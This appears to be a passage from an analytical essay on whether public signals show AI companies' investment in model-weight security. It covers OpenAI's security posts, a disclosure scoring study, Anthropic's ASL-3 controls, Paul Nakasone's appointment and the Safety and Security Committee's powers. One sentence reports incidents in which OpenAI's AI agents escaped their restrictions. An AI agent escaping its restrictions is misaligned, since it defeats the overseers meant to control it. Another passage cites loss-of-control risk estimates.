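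The allowance for exceptions is more serious. OpenAI explained that research requires rapid changes and that it was sometimes "vital to allow exceptions", with other safeguards to compensate. It also described AccessManager's policies as "stringent or flexible" depending on what they protected. Every large organization makes exceptions, and a company that denied it would be less believable. But security often depends on how common the exceptions are and how closely they are supervised. The outbound block still protects nearly everything if five projects a year bypass it under close supervision, but it protects little if most large training runs bypass it. OpenAI did not indicate which was closer to the truth.

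OpenAI openly withheld its methods for detecting intruders, which is reasonable. But neither post gives the security budget, the number of security staff or a schedule for unfinished work, all of which would be much safer to publish.

Claims about present practice also differ in how many people could contradict them. Anyone at OpenAI who has asked for access to weights knows whether AccessManager exists and whether more than one person had to approve the request, so a false claim about either would have been risky. Far fewer people know how well the company detects intruders, so an exaggerated claim about detection could have gone uncontradicted for years.

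### Could a weak company have written the June post?

There is a good case that outsiders can learn something from the June post, because its claims are specific enough to be wrong. OpenAI named nine contributors, whose colleagues would have noticed an invented system and whose future employers may ask about it. The post was also a recruiting notice that mentioned open jobs in its opening paragraphs and again at the end. Security engineers are skeptical readers, and those who took a job would soon have learned whether the description was true.

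Publishing the details also helped attackers somewhat. Someone who knows that staff request permissions through a service called AccessManager can write a more convincing fake email about an expiring permission. Such details help attackers more when a company's staff are careless or its other defenses are weak, so a company with weak security had more reason not to publish them.

The timing also counts slightly in OpenAI's favor. The post appeared three weeks after Sutskever and Leike left, and their departures may explain why the company published it then. But OpenAI probably did most of the work before they left, since it is unlikely to have built its own permissions service and connected it to GPT-4 in three weeks.

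However, most of the controls were standard. Any customer of a large cloud provider can switch on role-based permissions, network rules and managed key storage, and OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft's cloud was already well known. AccessManager took some engineering, but a small team could have built it.

The post also omits almost every number that would separate good security from bad. At one hypothetical company, 20 people can open the weights, permissions last eight hours, and three projects have exceptions. At another, 600 people can open them, permissions last a year, and 200 projects have exceptions. If both companies require several approvals, let permissions expire, and block outbound traffic by default, both could truthfully publish OpenAI's post word for word. The post's mention of a penetration test has the same problem, because a company that failed its test badly could also truthfully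 report having had one.

Some readers found the post more reassuring than its contents justified. Maginative's news report *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* said the details "reveal a thoughtfully designed, multi-layered security approach". The design may well be thoughtful, but the report was relaying OpenAI's own description. The Decoder was more careful with the May post, writing that OpenAI "proposes" six measures.

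### How other companies compared

The June post would be weak evidence, however detailed, if nearly every AI company had published something like it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected the information needed to check this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They examined 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including a commitment to protect the weights of unreleased models. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if they found evidence in its own public documents by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

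Three questions dealt with weights: whether the company keeps them in a suitably secure environment, whether it has a program to detect insider threats (staff who might steal or leak the weights), and whether it limits access to people whose jobs require it. General good practice in cloud security did not count.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat program | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
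| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Ten others, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia | No | No | No | 0% |
| Palantir | Credited by default | Credited by default | Credited by default | 100% |

Wang and colleagues gave two averages for weight security, 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The averages differ because of Palantir, a data analysis company that they did not regard as a developer of leading models. Their detailed tables give Palantir all three points by default, for a total of 11 out of 48, or 22.9 percent. Without those points, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17 percent, which fits their statement that 11 companies scored zero. The fairest number to quote is the average for the other 15 companies, 8 out of 45, or about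 18 percent.

OpenAI scored highest across all eight commitments, with 83 percent against an average of 53 percent. The June post was the evidence for its point on limited access and part of the evidence for its point on a secure environment. That post may therefore have raised OpenAI's score on weight security from zero to a tie for first among the model developers, even though publishing it did not change the company's defenses.

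The scores measure what companies disclose, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. A company with excellent but entirely secret defenses would have scored zero for weights, even though only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. OpenAI missed a point because the researchers found no company document describing an insider threat program. But the source they listed beside that score was an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", so OpenAI may have been building such a program without announcing it. Anthropic lost its point on access because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention weights.

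Still, statements like those in the June post were rare. Only three of the 15 companies in the study had documented limits on who could access their weights. Some of the others had less reason to, since Meta and Stability AI let anyone download their main models. The three that did were also large or prominent companies, with valuable weights and plenty of staff to write about protecting them, and such companies could be more open without being more secure. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems fair for the June post, which would raise an outsider's estimate that OpenAI's security was strong from 50 percent to 60 percent. The ratio for the May post should be barely above one. Neither estimate establishes whether the controls worked when someone tried to get past them.

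### More numbers, but no budget

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI*, published on March 26, 2025, has more figures than either of the 2024 posts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI that could do most valuable work as well as people. OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications for its cybersecurity grants and funded 28 projects. It was raising the top reward in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who find and report security flaws, from $20,000 to $100,000. It also had more than 400 million weekly users. None of these figures measures what OpenAI spent on its own security. The grants paid for outside research on subjects such as writing secure code, and the post does not give their total value.

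The bug bounty is the most interesting signal because a company with more flaws should expect to pay more rewards. If a company with strong security pays the top reward twice a year and one with weak security pays it 20 times, the program costs the first $200,000 and the second $2 million. A useful signal should cost the weak company more, as this one does, but if being believed is worth $10 million, as in the earlier example, the weak company will offer the reward too. It can also limit its bill by deciding that few reports qualify. OpenAI reserved the top reward for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" and did not report how many it had paid.

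The post improved on its predecessor's account of outside testing by naming SpecterOps as the firm that was continuously simulating attacks on OpenAI's systems. SpecterOps has a reputation to protect and would probably object if OpenAI invented or misdescribed its work. OpenAI did not publish the results. It listed its corporate, cloud and production systems among those being tested but did not name the research environment, although "cloud" could include it.

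OpenAI has also written some of what it wants from suppliers into its contracts. Its *Supplier Security Measures*, updated in June 2025, require each supplier to run a security program, review it at least once a year and put qualified senior staff in charge. These terms are stronger than a blog post because OpenAI can enforce them, but they bind the suppliers rather than OpenAI, and only OpenAI would know if it overlooked a breach.

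OpenAI remained vague about its spending. In a later document on security for OpenAI for Countries, its program for working with governments, the company wrote that "We invest deeply" in controlling access but gave no figure. By August 2026 it was more open about the burden, writing that stricter standards for research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### A company that named its attackers

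Anthropic published a comparable post on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It acted under its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic had not determined whether the new model needed the next level of protection, called ASL-3, but applied it as a precaution. The security measures included more than 100 controls, but that number means little on its own because a company can count one policy as one control or as ten.

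Anthropic's description of the attackers it was preparing for is more useful than OpenAI's because it shows which ones the company was not promising to stop. Anthropic said it was mainly defending against "sophisticated non-state actors", which would include criminal gangs but not the intelligence services of major powers. A company has little reason to invent such a limitation. OpenAI's May 2024 post referred only to "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims", which could include either group.

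Some of Anthropic's controls matched OpenAI's, such as requiring two people to authorize access to weights. Anthropic would probably have earned its missing point if it had stated this before the end of 2024. Its more distinctive measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. At a thousandth of that speed, the copy would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit works even against an intruder who has got past other defenses, though it probably inconveniences the company's own staff. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and wrote only that it expected them to become low enough over time.

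Anthropic was also more open about weaknesses, writing that it still had to improve its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the full report behind the post, acknowledges that the first version of the safeguards "will almost certainly not be perfect". The report also has a section on resourcing, which neither of OpenAI's 2024 posts covers.

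Critics could hold Anthropic to its security commitments because they were specific. In November 2025 the online essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that weights on rented computers can be no safer than the company that owns the computers. Anthropic had committed, with a little ambiguity, to withstand corporate espionage teams, including those at companies that host its weights. The essay concluded that Anthropic probably could not do this and was therefore probably breaking its own policy. That conclusion depends largely on whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders, because Anthropic had excluded the most sophisticated insiders from its commitment. Anthropic's deputy CISO, Jason Clinton, replied with a note on the essay. The charge remains unproven because the critic had no access to Anthropic's systems.

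OpenAI had raised the same danger in May 2024, when it wrote that weights "must not be accessible" to unauthorized cloud engineers. But it presented this as a requirement for future infrastructure, and gave no date and no statement of how far its own systems fell short. It had made no promise that anyone could accuse it of breaking. Anthropic's wording exposed it to a public accusation, and a company that knew its defenses were poor would have had good reason to be vaguer.

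## Paul Nakasone's appointment and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Eight days after OpenAI described the controls around its research systems, it announced that Paul Nakasone had joined its board. Nakasone had led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the US government's most sensitive networks, and Cyber Command, which handles cyber warfare for the US military. Donald Trump picked him for both jobs in 2018, and he kept them under Joe Biden. He retired in February 2024, four months before joining OpenAI, according to the Associated Press (AP) story in Fortune.

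In its notice of June 13, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the appointment "reflects OpenAI's commitment to safety and security". The only definite duty it gave Nakasone was to sit on the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which at that time could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI also expected his insights to help it understand how AI could detect and respond to cyberattacks, which often hit hospitals, schools and banks. It said it had to protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data, but it did not put Nakasone in charge of any of them or announce new money or staff for security.

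OpenAI's summary of Nakasone's career described his work at the NSA as safeguarding the country's digital infrastructure and improving its cyberdefense. It left out the interception of communications, which the agency is best known for and which critics raised within a day.

### What a director can do for a network

Suppose a director asks at a board meeting how many accounts can open the weights of the newest model, and the CISO answers 600. The director can say that this is far too many, ask for a plan to reduce it to 50, and vote against next year's budget if the plan doesn't appear. At most companies, a single director can do little more than that.

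Employees do the rest of the work. They have to find out what the other 550 people use their access for and build a narrower tool that lets those people keep working without touching the files. They also have to withdraw the old permissions, deal with the researchers whose experiments stop running, and check the logs for people who have found a way around the new rule. This could take a team of engineers several months. The director's question may have started all of it, but it will have no effect if the CISO's answer is wrong, the other directors don't support the request, or managers quietly let the deadline pass.

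Nakasone was well placed to ask such questions. He had commanded people who break into networks as well as people who defend them, so he would probably notice a weak answer sooner than a director from banking or retail. But he also worked at Vanderbilt University, where *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* lists him as founding director of the university's defense institute, a research professor and a special adviser to the chancellor. Grantable, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax filings, lists five hours for his work as an OpenAI director in 2024, which on these forms normally means hours per week. It lists the same figure for every other sitting director, including Sam Altman, so the number is probably a convention and not a measurement. Even if he worked twice as long, he would have had time to supervise a security program but not to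 run one.

### How the SSC changed

OpenAI's board formed the SSC on May 28, 2024, eleven days after Jan Leike publicly criticized the company's safety culture. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor, who chaired both the board and the committee; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer; and Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including Matt Knight, the head of security. The committee had 90 days to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's safeguards.

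The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed decisions, whereas the superalignment team that OpenAI had disbanded did research. The AP reported that the SSC replaced that team, but this was true only in the sense that the SSC was formed soon after the team was disbanded.

The SSC initially included the chief executive and the head of security, so it was partly reviewing its own members' work. The advantage was that the people who would have to carry out its recommendations were on the committee. OpenAI later gave up some of that advantage in exchange for independence. On August 8, it added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, to the board and the SSC (OpenAI, 2024). *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced on September 16 that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee, with Kolter as chair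 and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer listed, although OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams.

The public learned of the change mainly through news about Altman. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported that an independent board would run the committee. "Independent" here meant independent of management, but all four members still sat with Altman on OpenAI's board, which gave the committee its authority.

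Seligman's background received less attention than Nakasone's but was also relevant. As general counsel of Sony, she managed the aftermath of the 2014 break-in at Sony Pictures, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). So before Nakasone arrived, the SSC already had a member who had seen a serious breach from inside a company.

### What the SSC recommended on security

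Of OpenAI's announcements about the SSC, the September update comes closest to a statement about security investment. OpenAI wrote that it was pursuing tighter limits on which groups of staff can see which information, "additional staffing to deepen around-the-clock security operations teams", and continued investment in protecting its research and product systems. It was also considering an industry center where AI companies could share information about threats.

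The promise of staff is the most useful of these because staff can be counted, but OpenAI did not say how many people it would add. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and about five once they take holidays and sick leave. OpenAI's sentence would be equally true of a company adding one desk with about five people or ten desks with about 50. The word "pursuing" also leaves unclear whether anyone had approved the jobs.

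Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this came from the SSC. OpenAI said it was adopting the committee's recommendations, but some of the measures were "ongoing initiatives" that would have continued anyway. Nakasone may have pressed for more staff on night shifts, or Knight may have asked for them before Nakasone joined. OpenAI did not publish the committee's report or say what its members had disagreed about.

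### The power to delay a release

The September update also gave the SSC its best-known power, the power to delay a model's launch. Descriptions of that power have varied considerably.

| Date | Who described it | What the SSC could do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Make recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Delay a release, "along with the full board" |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, in an update on its voluntary commitments | Delay a release until safety concerns are resolved |
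| November 2025 | Kolter, in an AP interview | "Request delays" until certain mitigations are in place |
| June 2026 | Inside Philanthropy | Require fixes or delays before a model ships |
| September 2026 | A Ukrainian news report drawing on TechCrunch | Make the final decision on releases |

In the February document, OpenAI (2025) no longer mentioned the full board when it described the authority to delay a launch. The company may have given the SSC more power by then, or a writer may have shortened the sentence. In a dispute, managers who want to launch would have to satisfy the SSC's four members if it can order a delay, but could try to persuade the rest of the board to refuse if it can only request one.

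In October 2025, agreements between OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave the committee more weight. The attorneys general had been reviewing OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that under both agreements, decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. Under the California agreement, Kolter would not sit on the board of the new company, OpenAI Group, but could observe all its meetings and see the information it received about AI safety decisions. He and California's attorney general are the only people named in that agreement.

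Not For Private Gain, a campaign that monitored OpenAI's restructuring, said the outcome gave the nonprofit approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a release. It cautioned that how OpenAI implemented the structure could matter more than the legal terms.

Until then, OpenAI's board could have rewritten the SSC's powers or abolished it at an ordinary meeting. Now a change could break a promise to officials who can sue the company. This is what Fearon described as tying hands, and it makes the SSC's existence much better evidence of security investment than it was in May 2024. But the reported terms set no minimum for security spending or staff, so OpenAI could meet them all with a security team that is too small.

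The new structure also limits how independent the committee can be. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation. But when OpenAI completed the restructuring, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. If the SSC appealed to the Foundation against a decision by the Group's directors, it would mostly be appealing to those same directors.

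The power to delay releases is also poorly suited to protecting model weights. A model is worth stealing once its training ends, or even earlier, so a thief can take it while the SSC is still waiting for a safety report. Delaying the launch would leave the weights on the same research systems for longer. To reduce the risk of theft, the committee would have to restrict internal access to the model or pause training until the defenses improve. It can propose such measures because its remit covers security during development, but OpenAI has publicly specified only its power to delay releases.

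### How often the SSC has used it

OpenAI disclosed in September 2024 that the SSC had reviewed the criteria for launching its o1 model and the results of the safety evaluations. This shows that the committee was doing some work, but not whether its review changed anything. When the AP asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. He listed the security of model weights among the committee's concerns and described the October agreements as largely confirming powers the committee already had.

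Ten months later, there was still little evidence to judge by. OpenAI was facing questions about incidents in which its AI agents had escaped their restrictions. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for his view.

The SSC's veto can be effective even if the committee never uses it, because engineers who expect it to reject a model with a known flaw will fix the flaw first. But a committee that approves everything would also have no rejections on record. Interviews with the engineers or a yearly count of the releases the SSC delayed could distinguish these cases. The count wouldn't help an attacker, so the usual security argument for secrecy is weak here. Kolter may have a better reason not to publish it, since managers might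 speak less openly to a committee that reports on them.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told the AP that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire its own staff. He added that the commitments might turn out to be only words on paper and that nobody yet knew whether they would. Staff would help because four directors with other jobs depend on the company's briefings, which even three or four full-time analysts could check against the systems themselves.

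Nakasone has stayed longer than a purely ceremonial appointee might. In June 2026, two years after he joined, Inside Philanthropy still listed him on the Foundation's board and the SSC. Every Foundation director except Kolter also had a vote on OpenAI Group's board at that time. His long service suggests that he found no problem serious enough to resign over, or at least that he preferred to deal with any such problem from inside.

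### Why OpenAI might have wanted a former NSA chief

OpenAI said it wanted Nakasone for his expertise, which he certainly has. To show that this was the main reason, OpenAI would need to point to something he changed, such as a project he delayed or a budget he got the board to raise, and it has not done so. It did put him straight on the committee that deals with security, and three months later that committee recommended more security staff. That fits OpenAI's explanation, but it would also fit if the staff had already asked for the money to hire them.

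OpenAI could also get expert advice without offering a board seat. In May 2024 it named two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, as outside experts for the SSC to consult, and Joyce was already advising the company. But a director votes on managers' plans and an adviser doesn't, so a board seat was the right thing to offer if OpenAI wanted someone managers couldn't easily ignore.

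The explanation that OpenAI wanted access to government is at least as well supported. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, sees a pattern of OpenAI hiring prominent officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with government agencies. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Lee and sets Nakasone's appointment beside OpenAI's partnership with the defense company Anduril later in 2024. Letters or calendars showing that Nakasone introduced OpenAI to officials would settle the matter, but none are public. Federal law restricts retired generals of his rank from lobbying the Defense Department for two years. He could still be useful without lobbying, because he knows what intelligence agencies require of their suppliers and his name on the board may make officials more comfortable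 with the company.

This reading is partly good news for OpenAI's security, because a company that wants to serve intelligence agencies has to meet their standards. But the protection may cover only the systems the agencies use. A company could build them a secure, isolated service and leave its research network unchanged.

The timing is the strongest evidence for the charge that OpenAI wanted to reassure people after a bad month. Within a month of Ilya Sutskever's and Leike's departures, the board created the SSC and appointed Nakasone. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, called the SSC an apparent attempt to restore OpenAI's reputation for safety with a wary public, and its critic suggested that the company was using safety concerns to push through a revolving-door appointment. An internal message proposing a security appointment in response to the resignations would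 be much stronger evidence than the timing.

Nakasone's appointment may instead have been part of the board rebuilding that OpenAI began after Altman's return, which had already added Seligman and another director in March. Nakasone left the government only in February, and companies usually talk to a prospective director for weeks or months, so OpenAI may well have approached him before anyone resigned. In that case, the resignations could have affected the wording and timing of the notice more than the choice of person. The SSC's timing is harder to explain this way, because creating the committee took only a board decision.

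Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who revealed the agency's mass surveillance programs in 2013, made the most serious accusation, calling the appointment a betrayal of the rights of everyone on earth (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*). "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote the day after the announcement, adding that there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board.

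To support his charge, Snowden would need evidence that the NSA obtained ChatGPT users' conversations through Nakasone, or that OpenAI changed how it handled data after Nakasone arrived. Snowden offered neither and inferred the charge from Nakasone's former job. His claim that there was "only one reason" for the appointment is wrong, because there are at least three others. Directors also have no routine access to customers' conversations, and the government can use legal orders to demand data from an American company without an ally on its board. OpenAI also announced the appointment in a press release, which a secret arrangement probably would not have needed.

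A more modest worry is harder to dismiss: a board member who spent years in intelligence may see requests from intelligence agencies as more reasonable than other directors would. OpenAI has since moved closer to the military, and in March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who was building up its robotics work, resigned over its deal with the Pentagon. Marx (2026), reporting for NPR, described a wider dispute in which Anthropic's chief executive opposed the use of his company's software for domestic mass surveillance, while defense officials wanted to use commercial AI for any lawful purpose. That dispute concerns what AI companies agree to sell, and it is not evidence that OpenAI gave anyone its users' conversations or that Nakasone had any part in the Pentagon deal.

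These motives can coexist. There is decent evidence for both expertise and government access, and a wish to reassure the public probably influenced the timing. The surveillance charge has the least evidence. Any of the four could be true even if OpenAI did not increase its security budget.

### What the appointment cost

The direct cost of the appointment was small. ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings lists $99,030 in compensation for Nakasone in 2024, apparently all from organizations related to the nonprofit. He served for 202 days that year, so this is equivalent to about $180,000 for a full year. Kolter was paid $53,494, or about $134,000 on an annual basis, and three other directors received $140,000 each. The differences are not explained in the listing, but they could come from committee fees or the timing of payments. Any of these sums is probably less than a leading AI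 company spends on one experienced security engineer in a year.

A board seat also has value because its vote could have gone to someone else, although a company can add seats instead of choosing between candidates. In July 2026 OpenAI added the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read their arrival as preparation for a stock market listing. The appointments did not prove that OpenAI's accounts were in order. An appointment can show which audience a company has in mind while revealing little about the work that audience cares about.

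Snowden's criticism of the appointment may have driven away some OpenAI customers who care about privacy. That loss would be about the same whether OpenAI's security was strong or weak, so it cannot help outsiders tell which it was. If anything, it shows how much the company valued what Nakasone brought, including his standing with the government.

The risk to the appointee's reputation is more promising as evidence. A former NSA chief would be embarrassed if spies stole the company's data while he sat on its security committee, so he should be wary of joining a careless company. Whether his acceptance is evidence of good security depends on how much he values his reputation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company with strong security has a 1 percent chance each year of a humiliating break-in and one with weak security has a 10 percent chance. Over three years, the chances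 are about 3 percent and 27 percent. At $180,000 a year, the director would earn $540,000. If he values his reputation at $1 million, he would expect to lose $30,000 at the strong company and $270,000 at the weak one, and would accept either job. If he values it at $5 million, he would expect to lose $150,000 or $1.35 million, and would accept only the strong company's offer.

A distinguished person's decision to join a company's board can be evidence of security investment if he can tell beforehand which companies invest in security and which don't. Nakasone would have known what to ask, though OpenAI controlled what he saw. He might also have joined despite weak defenses, either because he expected the public to blame Altman or the CISO for a break-in or because he thought he could do the most good there.

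Even then, outsiders learn less from the appointment than they would from one person's decision, because a company that is turned down can ask someone else. Suppose each of five suitable retired officials would accept an offer from a strong company with a probability of 60 percent and from a weak one with a probability of 30 percent. Each acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2. But the chance that at least one of the five accepts is 99 percent for the strong company and 83 percent for the weak one, a ratio of only about 1.2. An outsider who thought the company was 50 percent likely to be strong should raise that estimate to about 54 percent. The ratio falls further if weak companies search harder because they have a greater need for a famous name.

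### Other companies, other appointments

Companies have recruited from the security services often enough to make comparison possible.

| Appointee | Company and date | Position | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keith Alexander | Amazon, September 2020 | Director | Former head of the NSA and Cyber Command |
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI, June 2024 | Director and SSC member | Former head of the NSA and Cyber Command |
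| Richard Fontaine | Anthropic, June 2025 | Member of the trust that helps choose its directors | Head of a national security research institute |
| A council of former officials and lawmakers | Anthropic, August 2025 | Advisers | Defense, intelligence and Congress |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, September 2026 | Foundation director, SSC member and non-voting observer on the Group's board | AI alignment researcher |
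| Dan Driscoll | OpenAI, November 2026 | Senior counselor | Former Secretary of the Army |

Alexander's appointment to Amazon's board is the closest match to Nakasone's. Amazon was then fighting the Pentagon's decision to award Microsoft a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, so it too had good reason to want someone who understood the government. Snowden also attacked the appointment. Four years later, Amazon scored low for weight security in the study by Wang and colleagues, which suggests that having a former NSA chief on the board did not make the company especially open about its defenses.

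Anthropic put its national security recruits further from daily management. Fontaine joined the trust, which influences the company by choosing directors, and the council advises on work with governments. Neither role includes responsibility for guarding Claude's weights. Three major companies have now made such appointments, so having a former security official no longer distinguishes one from another.

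Driscoll's job mainly concerns security outside OpenAI. On November 2, 2026, the company announced that he would advise on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, work with American allies, and help OpenAI's staff understand what security institutions need. It created the role for him. He has no board seat or vote on OpenAI's budget, and his previous job was running the Army. His hiring therefore supports Lee's view that OpenAI wants government business, but it provides almost no evidence about the company's own defenses.

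Christiano's appointment is the most unusual because he joined with a public warning. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated a 4 percent risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15 percent within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Because a company that wanted only praise would have avoided him, his appointment is better evidence of OpenAI's openness to criticism than the appointment of a director who praised it. Nakasone, by comparison, had said in OpenAI's notice that its dedication to its mission matched his own values.

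The OpenAI Foundation gave Christiano a seat on its board but only observer status at the company, the same arrangement as Kolter's. OpenAI had promised that a second Foundation director would have this arrangement within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano's appointment seems to fulfill that promise several weeks early. He kept his government job as a technical adviser, so the Foundation said he would recuse himself in that role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

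Christiano wrote that joining the SSC was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His main expertise is in how AI systems behave, not in network security, so his place on the committee is very weak evidence of how well OpenAI guards its weights.

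## What security chiefs and executives say in interviews

A company has less control over an interview than over a post or an appointment notice. The interviewer chooses the questions and can ask again if an answer is vague, and lawyers can't rewrite an executive's answer as it is spoken. Interviews occasionally produce admissions that would never have appeared in a press release. The company still decides who talks and to whom, and the speaker can refuse a question, as Zico Kolter did when the AP asked whether the SSC had ever halted a release.

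### Why an admission deserves more weight than praise

An executive's praise for the company's security is about as informative as the blog post in the earlier example, because executives at companies with weak security would offer it almost as readily as those at companies with strong security. An executive's answer to a harder question can be far more informative.

Suppose an interviewer asks an executive whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the company's model weights. To use invented numbers, say 20 percent of executives whose companies are vulnerable to this theft would admit it, while 1 percent of those whose companies aren't would wrongly say they were, out of modesty or because they misjudged their own defenses. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and should raise an outsider's estimate that the company is vulnerable from 50 percent to about 95 percent. The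 admission is strong evidence even though most executives of vulnerable companies wouldn't make it, because hardly anyone would make it if it were false.

An executive's admission of a security weakness is weaker evidence if the executive gains something by making it. The executive may want help from the government, or may hope that admitting a weakness will make later claims of strong security more believable. Suppose 20 percent of executives whose companies have the weakness would admit it, and 10 percent of those whose companies don't have it would claim it for such reasons. An outsider who thought the weakness was 50 percent likely before the interview should then raise that estimate to only 67 percent.

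### Dario Amodei in August 2023

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's security could keep a dedicated state from getting the weights of Claude 2. Amodei said that it depended how dedicated the state was, but that if stealing the weights were its top priority, "They would succeed." About half an hour later, he said that Anthropic's measures should stop most attackers, including a less determined state, but were not yet sufficient against a very determined one.

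In an earlier post on the same subject, *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic called for protection far beyond ordinary commercial practice and wrote that it was "in the process of implementing" its own recommendations. A careful reader could have inferred that the defenses were unfinished, but it took a direct question to learn that a state could probably steal the weights.

The admission did Anthropic little harm, though. The post had argued that governments as well as companies must be ready to protect advanced models, and that argument is stronger when a chief executive concedes that his company can't stop a major power. Many listeners would also have guessed the answer. Someone already 90 percent sure that a state could steal from a company of Anthropic's size should have become a little over 99 percent sure, even if they gave the admission a likelihood ratio of 20. The answer also didn't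 show how Anthropic compared with its rivals, which may have had the same weakness and kept quiet about it.

Amodei said there was "just no comparison" between Anthropic's security and that of most companies with 150 people. This is probably true, but it is less useful as evidence because most companies of that size own nothing that an intelligence service wants.

Amodei came closest to giving a number when he said that Anthropic's head of security thought about the problem in terms of how much a successful attack would cost. One of the company's goals was to make an attack more expensive than training a similar model from scratch. "We're not there yet," Amodei said. Elsewhere in the conversation, Patel suggested that models like GPT-4 and Claude 2 had cost about $100 million, and Amodei agreed that this was very broadly the right order of magnitude. Together, these answers suggest that Amodei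 believed in 2023 that a thief could succeed for less than roughly $100 million. That is a rough estimate of an attacker's costs, and Anthropic could have spent almost any amount on defenses and still fallen short of the goal. The goal also gets harder to meet as training gets more expensive. For a $10 billion training run, which Patel raised as a possibility within two to three years, an attack would have to cost a hundred times as much.

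Amodei was more specific about secrets other than weights. He said Anthropic shared each of its "compute multipliers", techniques that make training more efficient, only with the staff who needed to know about it, so a few people could leak all of them and a larger number could leak one. He said the company had introduced these limits over the previous few months, which implies that more people knew more of the secrets at the start of 2023. Anthropic's researchers would have noticed if none of this was true.

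Amodei also explained why a company's publicity is a poor guide to its security. He said AI companies compete to publish the best safety research because it attracts recruits, but security is "not something you can trumpet", since much of the work has to stay quiet. Outsiders mostly see the results, he said, and he wanted people to think worse of companies that leaked. When Patel asked whether the lack of known break-ins at big technology companies meant their defenses were good enough, Amodei replied that thieves may steal things and use them silently. If he was right, judging companies by their known leaks would favor some that had been robbed without anyone discovering it.

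### Jason Clinton in December 2023

Four months later, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's CISO, estimated in an interview that he spent "almost half" of his working time protecting the file containing Claude's weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. He added that the weights got more of the company's security resources than anything else. He did not say how large those resources were, so his statements don't show how much Anthropic invested in protecting the weights.

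The VentureBeat article has better evidence about authority. It described Clinton as one of only three senior leaders who reported directly to Amodei, which anyone at Anthropic could have contradicted. A security chief who reports to the chief executive can object to a risky plan without first persuading a manager whose main job is to ship products. A company that treated security as a chore would be less likely to set up this reporting line.

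Clinton admitted to a shortage of qualified security engineers and said that AI security experts did not exist yet. The shortage was real, but it was easy to admit because it affected every company in the industry and Clinton was partly trying to recruit the "best security engineers who are willing to learn".

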